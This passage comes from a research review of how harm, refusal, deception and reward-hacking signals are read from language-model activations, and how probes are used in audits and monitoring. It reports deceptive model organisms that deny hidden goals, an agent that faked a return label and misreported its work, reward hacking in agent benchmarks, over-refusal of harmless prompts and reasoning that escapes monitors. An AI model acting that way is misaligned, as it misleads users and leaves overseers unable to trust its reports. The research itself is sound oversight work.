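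Prompt format is a more serious problem, because the instruct models received their usual chat format and the base models did not. Weng and colleagues repeated the measurement on six pairs, giving both models in each pair identical text. The instruct models still had more refusal writing in all six, but the share from the last quarter rose in only two. Their strongest layers ranged from 58% to 89% of the model's depth. The increase in refusal writing is therefore well supported, but its concentration in the last quarter depends partly on the chat format.

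### From attention to the MLPs

The probe scores and refusal writing don't show that one leads to the other, so Weng and colleagues tested this using matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. They inserted attention updates from one prompt while the model processed the other, which shifted R at the output. They then repeated the insertion while resetting the MLP updates in some later layers to their original values. If attention influences refusal through those MLPs, resetting them should remove much of the shift. For comparison, they reset the attention updates in the same layers instead.

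| Model | Depth of inserted attention updates | Depth of reset layers | Shift removed by resetting MLPs | Shift removed by resetting attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32–55% | 71–74% | 27% | −15% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46–54% | 57–66% | 79% | −35% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 51–60% | 68–74% | 83% | 19% |

A negative figure means the reset made the shift larger. The model's answers changed too. In a larger version of the test, Gemma 4 12B refused 14 of 100 harmless prompts without intervention, 58 after the researchers inserted attention updates from harmful prompts, and 16 when they also reset the later MLPs.

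These results support a path from attention in the middle of the network to later MLPs, but its strength varies by model. In Qwen3.5-9B, resetting the MLPs removed only 11–19% of the shift. The path also doesn't depend on a few special layers. In Gemma 4 12B, resetting a random set of later MLPs removed 74% of the shift from harmful prompts, compared with 82% for the chosen set.

The depths in the table also differ from the paper's short summary, which describes them as "early attention" and "late MLPs". Attention improved the harm probes most in the early layers, but the test inserted updates near the middle of the network. Most refusal writing occurred in the last quarter of the network. The reset layers come just before that quarter because Weng and colleagues looked for the first layers where the writing became sustained.

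### Separate directions, and separate moments

Kompella and Mahajan (2026), in *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, found a similar order in Sarvam-30B, a 19-layer reasoning model for English and Indian languages. They calculated a harm direction from the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, and a refusal direction from the difference between refused and answered ones. Refused and answered requests differed most along the harm direction at layer 9, halfway through the model. The change in activations that accompanied refusal was largest at the last layer and almost perpendicular to the harm direction (cosine at most 0.10).

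Kompella and Mahajan could still cause refusals by adding the harm direction, but this worked less often at later layers. Adding it at layer 8, 44% of the way through the network, turned 93% of harmful answers into refusals. That share fell to 47% at layer 12 (67% of the way through) and 29% at layer 14 (78%).

Adding the direction affected the output only when it was added at every token the model generated. Adding it in a single pass through the network made refusal words more likely for about two layers, but the effect disappeared before the output. The harm signal therefore seems to influence refusal over many tokens.

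Weng and colleagues saw something similar in six Qwen models that reason before answering. Harm remained readable throughout the reasoning, but the MLPs added little refusal signal until just before the first word of the answer. Their contribution also rose at that point when the researchers turned reasoning off. A reading from the right layer midway through the reasoning could therefore show recognition of harm and almost no sign of the coming refusal.

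In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared harm and refusal directions in Llama 3.1 8B. The two were most similar around layer 12, at 39% of the model's depth, and most different between layers 20 and 28, at 65–90%. In Sarvam-30B, they were nearly perpendicular at every layer. The way the directions were defined may explain the difference. Chua and colleagues calculated both from harmful and harmless prompts and took the refusal direction at a token just after the request, so it could include some information about harm. That would make the two directions look more alike in the middle layers.

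If late layers mostly represent the coming refusal, harmless requests that a model wrongly refuses should look like harmful ones in those layers. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in Llama 2 7B Chat in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*. Harmful prompts and harmless ones that the model tends to refuse formed distinct groups at layer 13, about 40% of the way through, and overlapped more in deeper layers. The evidence comes from plots that show only the activations' main directions of variation, so the groups could still be separate along other directions.

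In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), the average projection of harmful prompts onto a harm direction rises at every step from layer 8 to layer 32, rather than peaking in the middle. But the residual stream also grows with depth, so this rise doesn't necessarily mean that harm becomes easier to detect.

### Safety neurons, weights and sensitive layers

Other researchers have tried to locate the parts of a network responsible for safety. Their results seem to conflict, but the studies used different methods on different models.

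In *Tripwire*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for neurons that are more active on harmful prompts. They tested every neuron for a statistically significant difference in activity between 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, removed those that were also strongly active on ordinary exam questions, and ranked the rest by AUROC. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the number of top-ranked neurons rose sharply around layers 8–14 and peaked at layers 12–16. In Qwen2.5-7B, most were in layers 15–21.

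These neurons are selected only by what activates them, but they also affect refusal. Zhao and colleagues held 2,500 of them at the values typical of harmful prompts whenever a detector flagged a request. In Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the attack success rate from 33.1% to 0.5%. When they held the neurons at these values all the time, the model refused 31% of ordinary requests.

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen with 28 layers and one based on Llama with 32. They tested the Qwen-based pair on 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying all the MLP weights restored 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights restored 8. This is consistent with MLPs having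 a larger role than attention in writing the refusal signal.

The researchers also copied MLP weights in blocks of four layers, adding the most useful remaining block each time. All six searches, covering two pairs of models and three sets of prompts, chose layers 8–11 first. But these layers only tied with other blocks on the number of refusals in two searches, and led by a single refusal in the other four. On the 100 prompts, copying layers 8–11 alone restored 13 refusals, compared with 11 for layers 20–23. Blocks could also interfere with one another, since six of the seven blocks together restored 64 refusals, more than all seven did.

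Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, scaled the output of one layer at a time up or down and measured how the number of safe answers to harmful requests changed. Across 18 languages, the most sensitive layer was layer 8 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 9 in Llama 3 8B and layer 19 in Qwen3-8B. Individual languages had other peaks. In Llama 3.1 8B, these were at layers 12–14 for Japanese and Korean, and at layers 18–19 and 29 for Dutch.

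Li and colleagues also examined SAE features active on harmful requests in Llama 3.1 8B. At layer 3 these mainly concerned words such as "lying" and "spying", at layer 7 concrete situations such as making a bomb, at layer 11 intent and deception, and at layer 15 broad categories such as illegal activity. These are selected examples, but they suggest that different layers contain different information about the same request.

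Converting the layers to relative depth separates the effect of the method from that of the model:

| Measurement | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|
| Layer most sensitive to scaling (Li and colleagues) | 26–29% | 54% |
| First block of MLP weights chosen (Zong and colleagues) | 26–35% | 30–41% |
| Half of the network whose weights restore more refusals (Zong and colleagues) | First half | Second half |
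| Main concentration of safety neurons (Zhao and colleagues) | 39–52% | 56–78% |
| Layer with the most MLP refusal writing, using identical text (Weng and colleagues) | 58% | 61% and 85% |

The Qwen models have the later position in every row. The difference in the second row means little, because the block is layers 8–11 in both models and the Qwen-based one has fewer layers. The other rows are more informative, especially the comparison of halves. In the Qwen-based model, copying all the weights in the first half restored 24 of 100 refusals, and copying those in the second half restored 44. In the Llama-based model, the first half restored 30 of 90 and the second half restored 2. So the studies agree better than their layer numbers suggest, and some of the apparent conflict comes from differences between model families.

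There are too few models to treat this pattern as a rule, and the Qwen models come from several generations that were trained differently. The MLP-resetting test is also an exception, since sustained refusal writing began deeper in Llama 3.1 8B than in Qwen3-8B.

Within the Llama models, the measurements range from 26% to 58% of depth. Changing an early layer also changes the input to all later ones, so scaling and weight copying can score a layer highly even if it only prepares information for a refusal produced later. Ranking neurons by their activations favours layers where harm is easy to detect, while measuring refusal writing with the logit lens favours layers whose output the lens can read. The results fit a process that begins with recognition at about 26% of depth and ends with refusal at about 58%. Because the methods favour different layers, the table's rows are not competing positions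 for a single safety mechanism.

### Using a danger signal in an audit

A probe for harm can be accurate without showing whether a model is safe. For example, an auditor who saw only the AUROC couldn't tell the base models in Weng and colleagues' study from the instruct models.

Refusal may also depend on only part of the information that a probe can read. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports this for harm in four models, which also differed in when they committed to refusing. In Sarvam-30B, the harm directions for English and the Indian languages were nearly the same at layer 11 (cosine about 0.90), yet the model refused less reliably in the Indian languages. A harm probe could therefore work well in every language even though the model's behaviour differs between them.

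The absence of a danger signal in the prompt doesn't show that a request is safe either. Chua and colleagues found that some disguised requests barely activated the harm direction while the model was reading them, but activated it once the model was writing the harmful answer. In other cases, the harm direction was active from the start but the refusal direction was weak. An auditor would need to measure both directions, in both the prompt and the answer, to tell whether the model failed to recognise harm or recognised it and failed to act on it.

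Weng and colleagues tested whether the harm and refusal signals are more useful together. Before a model answered, a classifier used the model's activations to decide whether to add a reminder to be safe, to be helpful, or both. Their error measure averaged the rate of harmful answers with the rates of wrongful refusal on two sets of harmless requests. Across eight models, the average error was 38.1% with the harm signal alone, 35.0% with the refusal signal alone and 30.3% with both. The two signals therefore contain different information. Even with both, the models gave harmful answers to 35% of the harmful prompts, all of which had drawn harmful answers before.

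Zong and colleagues note that even small amounts of later training can weaken refusal, so a refusal signal from one version of a model may not hold for the next. Auditors therefore need to test the model's answers as well as its activations, and repeat both tests after each update. Probes for deception could have the same gap between a readable signal and the model's behaviour, but harm probes have the advantage that people can check their readings against the request itself.

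## Deception and reward-hacking probes: where the signal is readable

People can usually recognize a harmful request by reading it, but often can't recognize a lie that way, because the same words can be honest from one model and dishonest from another. Deception probes try to detect lies from the model's activations. The best-known layer sweep, from 2025, found that these probes work best about two-thirds of the way through a model. Later work with more varied lies found a readable signal over a wider range of depths, but a probe trained on one kind of lie often failed on another, even at a layer where the signal was strong.

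### Training a probe and choosing its layer

To train a deception probe, researchers collect honest and deceptive answers, run the model on each one and save the activation h at a chosen token in every layer. For each layer they fit a separate logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the answer is deceptive:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

Here w holds one weight for each number in the activation, and b is a constant. The loss for an example is −log p if the answer is deceptive and −log(1 − p) if it is honest. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the average loss, while the language model's weights stay fixed. A probe that always gives 0.5 has a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69.

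Researchers can test each layer's probe on new answers, plot the scores by depth, and pick the layer that scores best. They then need a third set of answers for the final score, because the winning layer's score on the answers used to choose it tends to be too high, as in the audits of planted behaviours. They can also use a layer from earlier work, or combine several layers.

The choice of token also affects how probe accuracy changes with depth. Some researchers read only the last token of the answer, while others average over all tokens or take the highest score. A probe on the last token may fail in an early layer because attention has not yet moved information from the rest of the answer to that token.

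### The peak at two-thirds depth

*Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) tested probes across the layers of six models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Four were Qwen2.5 chat models and two were DeepSeek models trained to reason before answering. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as nutrition and international law. The probes classified each argument as deceptive or honest from its last token.

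In early layers the probes performed at chance, with about 50% accuracy. Accuracy peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and declined slightly after that. Peak accuracy was at chance in the 1.5-billion-parameter models, 70–80% in the larger Qwen models and above 90% in the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

The smallest models were also worse at deceiving. 66.5% of the smallest Qwen model's responses counted as deceptive, compared with 79.2% for the largest. This difference probably isn't enough to explain the chance-level results. Even if a third of the arguments labelled deceptive were honest, a perfect detector would agree with the labels about 83% of the time. The small models more likely lack a clear linear signal, at least at the last token.

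The curve for the larger models fits the expected order of processing, in which probes for meaning approach full strength by the middle of the network. But every deceptive argument also defended a wrong answer, so the probes may have detected falsehood or strained reasoning instead of an intention to mislead. Boxo and colleagues acknowledge that asking for incorrect arguments may not capture true deception.

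### Up to 100 directions

A linear probe reads one direction, w. To find out whether others carry the same information, Boxo and colleagues used iterative nullspace projection. After training a probe, they removed its direction from every activation and trained another probe on what was left. If w has length 1, the new activation is

h′ = h − (w · h) w

They repeated this until the probes did no better than chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in the largest Qwen model and the larger DeepSeek model.

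These counts don't show that a model has 100 separate representations of deception. Suppose lies and honest answers differ along a single direction, and a probe's estimate of it is off by 30 degrees. Removing the estimated direction leaves sin 30°, or half, of the original difference for the next probe to find. Some later rounds could therefore be removing what earlier rounds missed of the same direction.

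Redundancy makes detection easier for an auditor who reads one layer, because the probe doesn't have to use one particular direction. But two probes at that layer can use different directions, so they may give the same results on the training examples and different results on a new kind of lie. Redundancy within a layer also doesn't help an auditor who chooses the wrong layer, and in this study an auditor who read only the early layers would have found nothing.

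### The same lies at two depths

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested the two-thirds rule on Mistral Small 3.1, a 24-billion-parameter model. They compared probes at 20% of the model's depth, the setting in an existing benchmark of lies, with probes at 66%, which they chose because of the peak in *Caught in the Act*. The training data included 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, and the test lies, taken from the benchmark, were quite different.

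In one test set, the model had to convince the user of something untrue about itself, such as that it was human. In another, it kept the user's gender secret and denied knowing it. In the last two, which involved harmful situations, it either chose a wrong answer to a question about dangerous knowledge or denied having that knowledge. The table gives AUROCs for the ordinary logistic probe and for a reference probe, which Moustafa and colleagues trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half.

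| Test set | Ordinary probe, 20% | Ordinary probe, 66% | Reference probe, 20% | Reference probe, 66% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrue claims about itself | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Secret about the user | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wrong answer under harmful pressure | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Denial of dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

The ordinary probe did better at the deeper layer on the first two sets and much worse on the third. Moustafa and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may weaken surface cues that help detect lies told under harmful pressure. But the reference probe did slightly better at the deeper layer on both harmful-pressure sets, which suggests instead that the signal was still there at 66% depth but no longer matched the direction learned from ordinary lies.

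An AUROC far below 0.5 still indicates a signal, but a reversed one. At 0.14, the probe ranked honest answers above lies in 86% of pairs, so reversing its output would have made it a fairly good detector. An auditor would need labelled examples of that kind of lie to know to reverse it.

The reference probe also has limits. It read the activations at a follow-up question, "Was your last response deceptive?", with the answer "No" already filled in, while the ordinary probe averaged over the original response. The reference probe may also have learned incidental differences between the lies and the honest answers in each set. The study tested only two depths, so it can't locate where performance peaks, but it does show that the best layer for detecting one kind of lie isn't necessarily the best for others.

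### How much the layer matters

*Caught in the Act* and *Beyond Liars' Bench* varied the layer but little else in the probes' training. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) compared the effect of the layer with that of other choices by training 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B. The probes used layers 20, 25 and 31 (49%, 61% and 76% of the way through the model).

The probe's training examples were simple statements of fact, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal. Each statement appeared once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be deceptive. The researchers left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe was trained only on activations from before the statement became true or false. It therefore had to learn how the instruction changed the model's state.

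In an analysis of variance, the wording of the two instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, the layer for 2.7%, the set of facts for 2.5% and the selection of tokens for 0.6%. If the AUROCs had a standard deviation of 0.10, the instructions would account for a typical difference of about 0.084 and the layer for about 0.016. In Llama 3.3 70B, the layer's share was larger, at 5.8%, but the instructions still accounted for 71.0%.

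The small share attributed to layer applies only to the range of depths tested. All three Gemma layers lie between halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model, near the peak in *Caught in the Act*. Including a very early layer could have increased the share considerably. The analysis also averages performance over several datasets, which can hide opposite effects. In the Mistral results, the ordinary probe's average AUROC was 0.49 at the shallower layer and 0.46 at the deeper one, even though its AUROC on individual test sets changed by as much as 0.33.

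Natarajan and colleagues then fixed the layer at 20 and tested the probes on ten datasets. A probe with standard instructions had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative reached 0.721. Choosing a different probe for each dataset, from a group trained on instructions for particular types of deception, raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain was on questions that gave the model an incentive to misstate facts it had learned. The standard probe scored 0.374 on these, and one trained on dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697.

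Like a best-layer score, the 0.797 is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing its score on that dataset. Their synthetic tests suggest that an auditor who knows the type of deception in advance can get some of the benefit. As with Mistral, though, the signal was present almost everywhere. Probes trained and tested on the same dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The main difficulty at this layer was finding a direction that works for lies the training data doesn't cover.

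### Reading several layers together

One response to this problem is to use more varied training data. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Half of the transcripts contain statements that the model had reason to know were false. In most cases the truth appears earlier in the transcript, so the researchers could label a lie without guessing what the model believed. A typical example adds a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or dishonest reply.

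They trained probes at six depths, from 30% to 90% of the way through each model. They then averaged the probes from every layer with a training loss below 0.6, rather than choosing the best one. This rule doesn't use the test data. All six layers passed in every model, with a highest loss of 0.51, so the signal is readable from well before the middle to near the end. A loss of 0.51 is modest, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 60% each time. The rule also doesn't rank the layers, so the signal could still peak about two-thirds of the way through.

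In a realistic test, the researchers gave AI agents an ordinary task and a hidden side task that the user hadn't requested. After each action, they added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. The probe's score was the difference between its readings for the replies "No" and "Yes". The strongest probe had an AUROC of 0.987 in one such environment, compared with 0.977 for the strongest monitor that used only the agent's actions.

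Some of the probes combined information from several layers and many tokens. On Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, these scored 0.98, while the average of the single-layer linear probes scored 0.89. A nonlinear version of the single-layer probes, which read the same layers and the same token, scored 0.94, so part of the difference comes from nonlinearity rather than depth. The rest could come from combining layers or from reading more tokens. On the other large models, all the probe types scored within 0.05 of one another.

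Probes matter most for lies that no reader could detect from the text. Hollinsworth and colleagues tested eight model organisms that pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. On five of them, the probes separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997. But the probability the model assigned to an admission worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the main probe.

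One of these organisms steers customers towards a fictional cloud provider, but only when the system prompt says that the user is an enterprise customer. The probe caught 94% of the model's false denials of this goal to enterprise users, with a 2% false-alarm rate. When the prompt described a free-tier user, the probe flagged only 2% of the denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that in the free-tier case the model may "believe" it has no hidden goal. An auditor who never tests the enterprise prompt could therefore miss the goal at every layer.

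### False alarms over 10,000 agent turns

Zhang, Yan and colleagues' *AgentDecept* (2026) illustrates a serious practical problem that a high AUROC can also hide. The benchmark has agents do everyday tasks in simulated applications, under pressures such as a conflicting order from an authority or a corrupted file. In one task, an agent had to forward a return label but couldn't read the attachment. It wrote its own "return label" file, sent that instead, and told the user it had sent the printable label. It scored higher on task completion than an agent that admitted the problem.

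Nine models attempted 477 tasks, and a judge model compared each agent's report with the record of what it had seen and done. Among runs with a clear verdict, the judge classified 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's as deceptive, 16.5% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's. Most of the deceptive runs contained an explicit false claim.

The researchers then replayed Gemini transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations at layer 27. They scored each run by its highest token score. The probe for false claims had an AUROC of 0.979. At a threshold that produced false alarms on 2% of neutral turns, it detected 56.8% of the runs with false claims. At a 1% false alarm rate, it detected only 18.9%.

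Runs averaged 16 turns, so 10,000 turns are about 625 runs. Suppose that 16% of them contain a false claim, which is close to the deception rate for Gemini 3.8 Flash. That makes 100 deceptive runs. At a rate of 1.6%, close to GPT-6 Astra's, there would be 10. If each deceptive run has one deceptive turn, nearly all of the 10,000 turns are neutral, and the probe would produce these results:

| False alarms per neutral turn | Total false alarms | Runs caught out of 100 | Runs caught out of 10 |
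|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | About 100 | 19 | 2 |
| 2% | About 200 | 57 | 6 |
| 5% | About 500 | 100 | 10 |

At a 2% false-positive rate, about 22% of the alarms would be correct at the higher base rate and 3% at the lower one. Tightening the threshold to 1% would reduce both shares, because it halves the false alarms but loses two-thirds of the correct ones.

Reviewing whole runs could take much less work than reviewing every alarm. An AUROC of 0.979 means that when one deceptive run is paired with one honest run, the honest run scores higher in only 2.1% of pairs. At the 2% setting, 43.2% of deceptive runs fall below the threshold, and any honest run above the threshold outscores all of those. At most 0.021/0.432, or about 5%, of honest runs can therefore be above the threshold. With 525 honest runs, reviewers would dismiss at most about 25 and catch 57 deceptive runs. At the lower base rate,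 they would dismiss up to 30 and catch 6.

This calculation assumes that the AUROC compares whole runs and that the researchers set the threshold on turns from the same runs. The 200 false alarms would then have to cluster in a few transcripts. The catch rates are also uncertain because the test included only 37 runs with false claims. A 95% confidence interval for the 56.8% catch rate is about 41% to 71%.

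Zhang and colleagues used a single layer, so their results provide little evidence about the best depth. They also probed a model while it read a transcript it had not produced. Such a probe can detect a contradiction between a report and earlier tool results, as a text classifier would, but it has no access to anything the model that produced the transcript represented but did not write down.

### Probes for reward hacking

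Reward hacking means getting a high score on a task without doing what its designers wanted, for example by exploiting a bug in the test. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire reports finding it in 50–96% of runs of Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max on three agent benchmarks, depending on the model and benchmark. Its examples range from reasoning about hidden tests to copying a remembered solution despite instructions to solve the problem independently.

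Goodfire used simple synthetic code examples, rather than these long transcripts, to calculate a difference in means, the same kind of vector that researchers use for steering. A probe can then score a new activation by how far it extends along that vector.

A direction calculated this way could reflect some quirk of the synthetic code. To check, Goodfire looked for the internet text that activated it most. One passage describes manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests instead of in ordinary use. Another describes an image-conversion system that hid information in an almost imperceptible signal for later use. Neither passage is a programming exercise, which suggests that the direction represents something more general, such as gaming a measure.

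However, this evidence comes from text the model reads, and both passages are about cheating by someone else. A direction that responds to the topic of cheating could also be active when an agent notices a loophole and decides not to use it. A monitor needs to distinguish that agent from one that exploits the loophole.

Goodfire reports that its probes catch hacks that a language model misses when it reads the agent's written reasoning, and that they generalise well beyond their training data. The very high rate of hacking also makes monitoring easier. If half of all runs involve hacking, a detector that catches 57% of hacking runs and falsely flags 2% of honest ones will be correct in 97% of its alarms. If only 1% of runs involve hacking, that figure falls to 22%. Good results during training, where hacking is common, therefore may not carry over to everyday use.

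Probes also add little when the hack is already obvious from the output. *Linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* used reinforcement learning to train a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic problems, with a deliberate bug in the answer checker. Linear probes detected the resulting hacks almost perfectly, but so did simple methods such as string matching. The model learned only obvious hacks, so the experiment couldn't show whether probes would help with subtle ones.

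### Activation monitors in production

Developers can tolerate more false alarms if a probe is only a first filter. In *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), OpenAI describes internal monitoring that starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI calls the probe stage "Layer 0", meaning a stage of monitoring, not a layer of the network. In such a system, a later stage could dismiss most of the 200 false alarms in the example above, but it could catch the 43 missed runs only if it also examined runs the probe hadn't flagged.

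Anthropic also uses activations in production. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that some of the company's monitors are now based on tools for translating activations into text, but he doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is similarly cautious about monitoring in general. In its *Technical primer* (2026), AISI describes many of the techniques as new, with limits that researchers don't yet understand well, and expects that some of the most useful ones could degrade as AI develops.

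Reading a model's written reasoning is one of the techniques at risk. Lindsey says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. As more of the reasoning stays inside the model, text-only monitors get less information. Replaying the transcript through a second model, as Zhang and colleagues did, can't recover reasoning the first model didn't write down, so the monitor has to read the acting model's activations.
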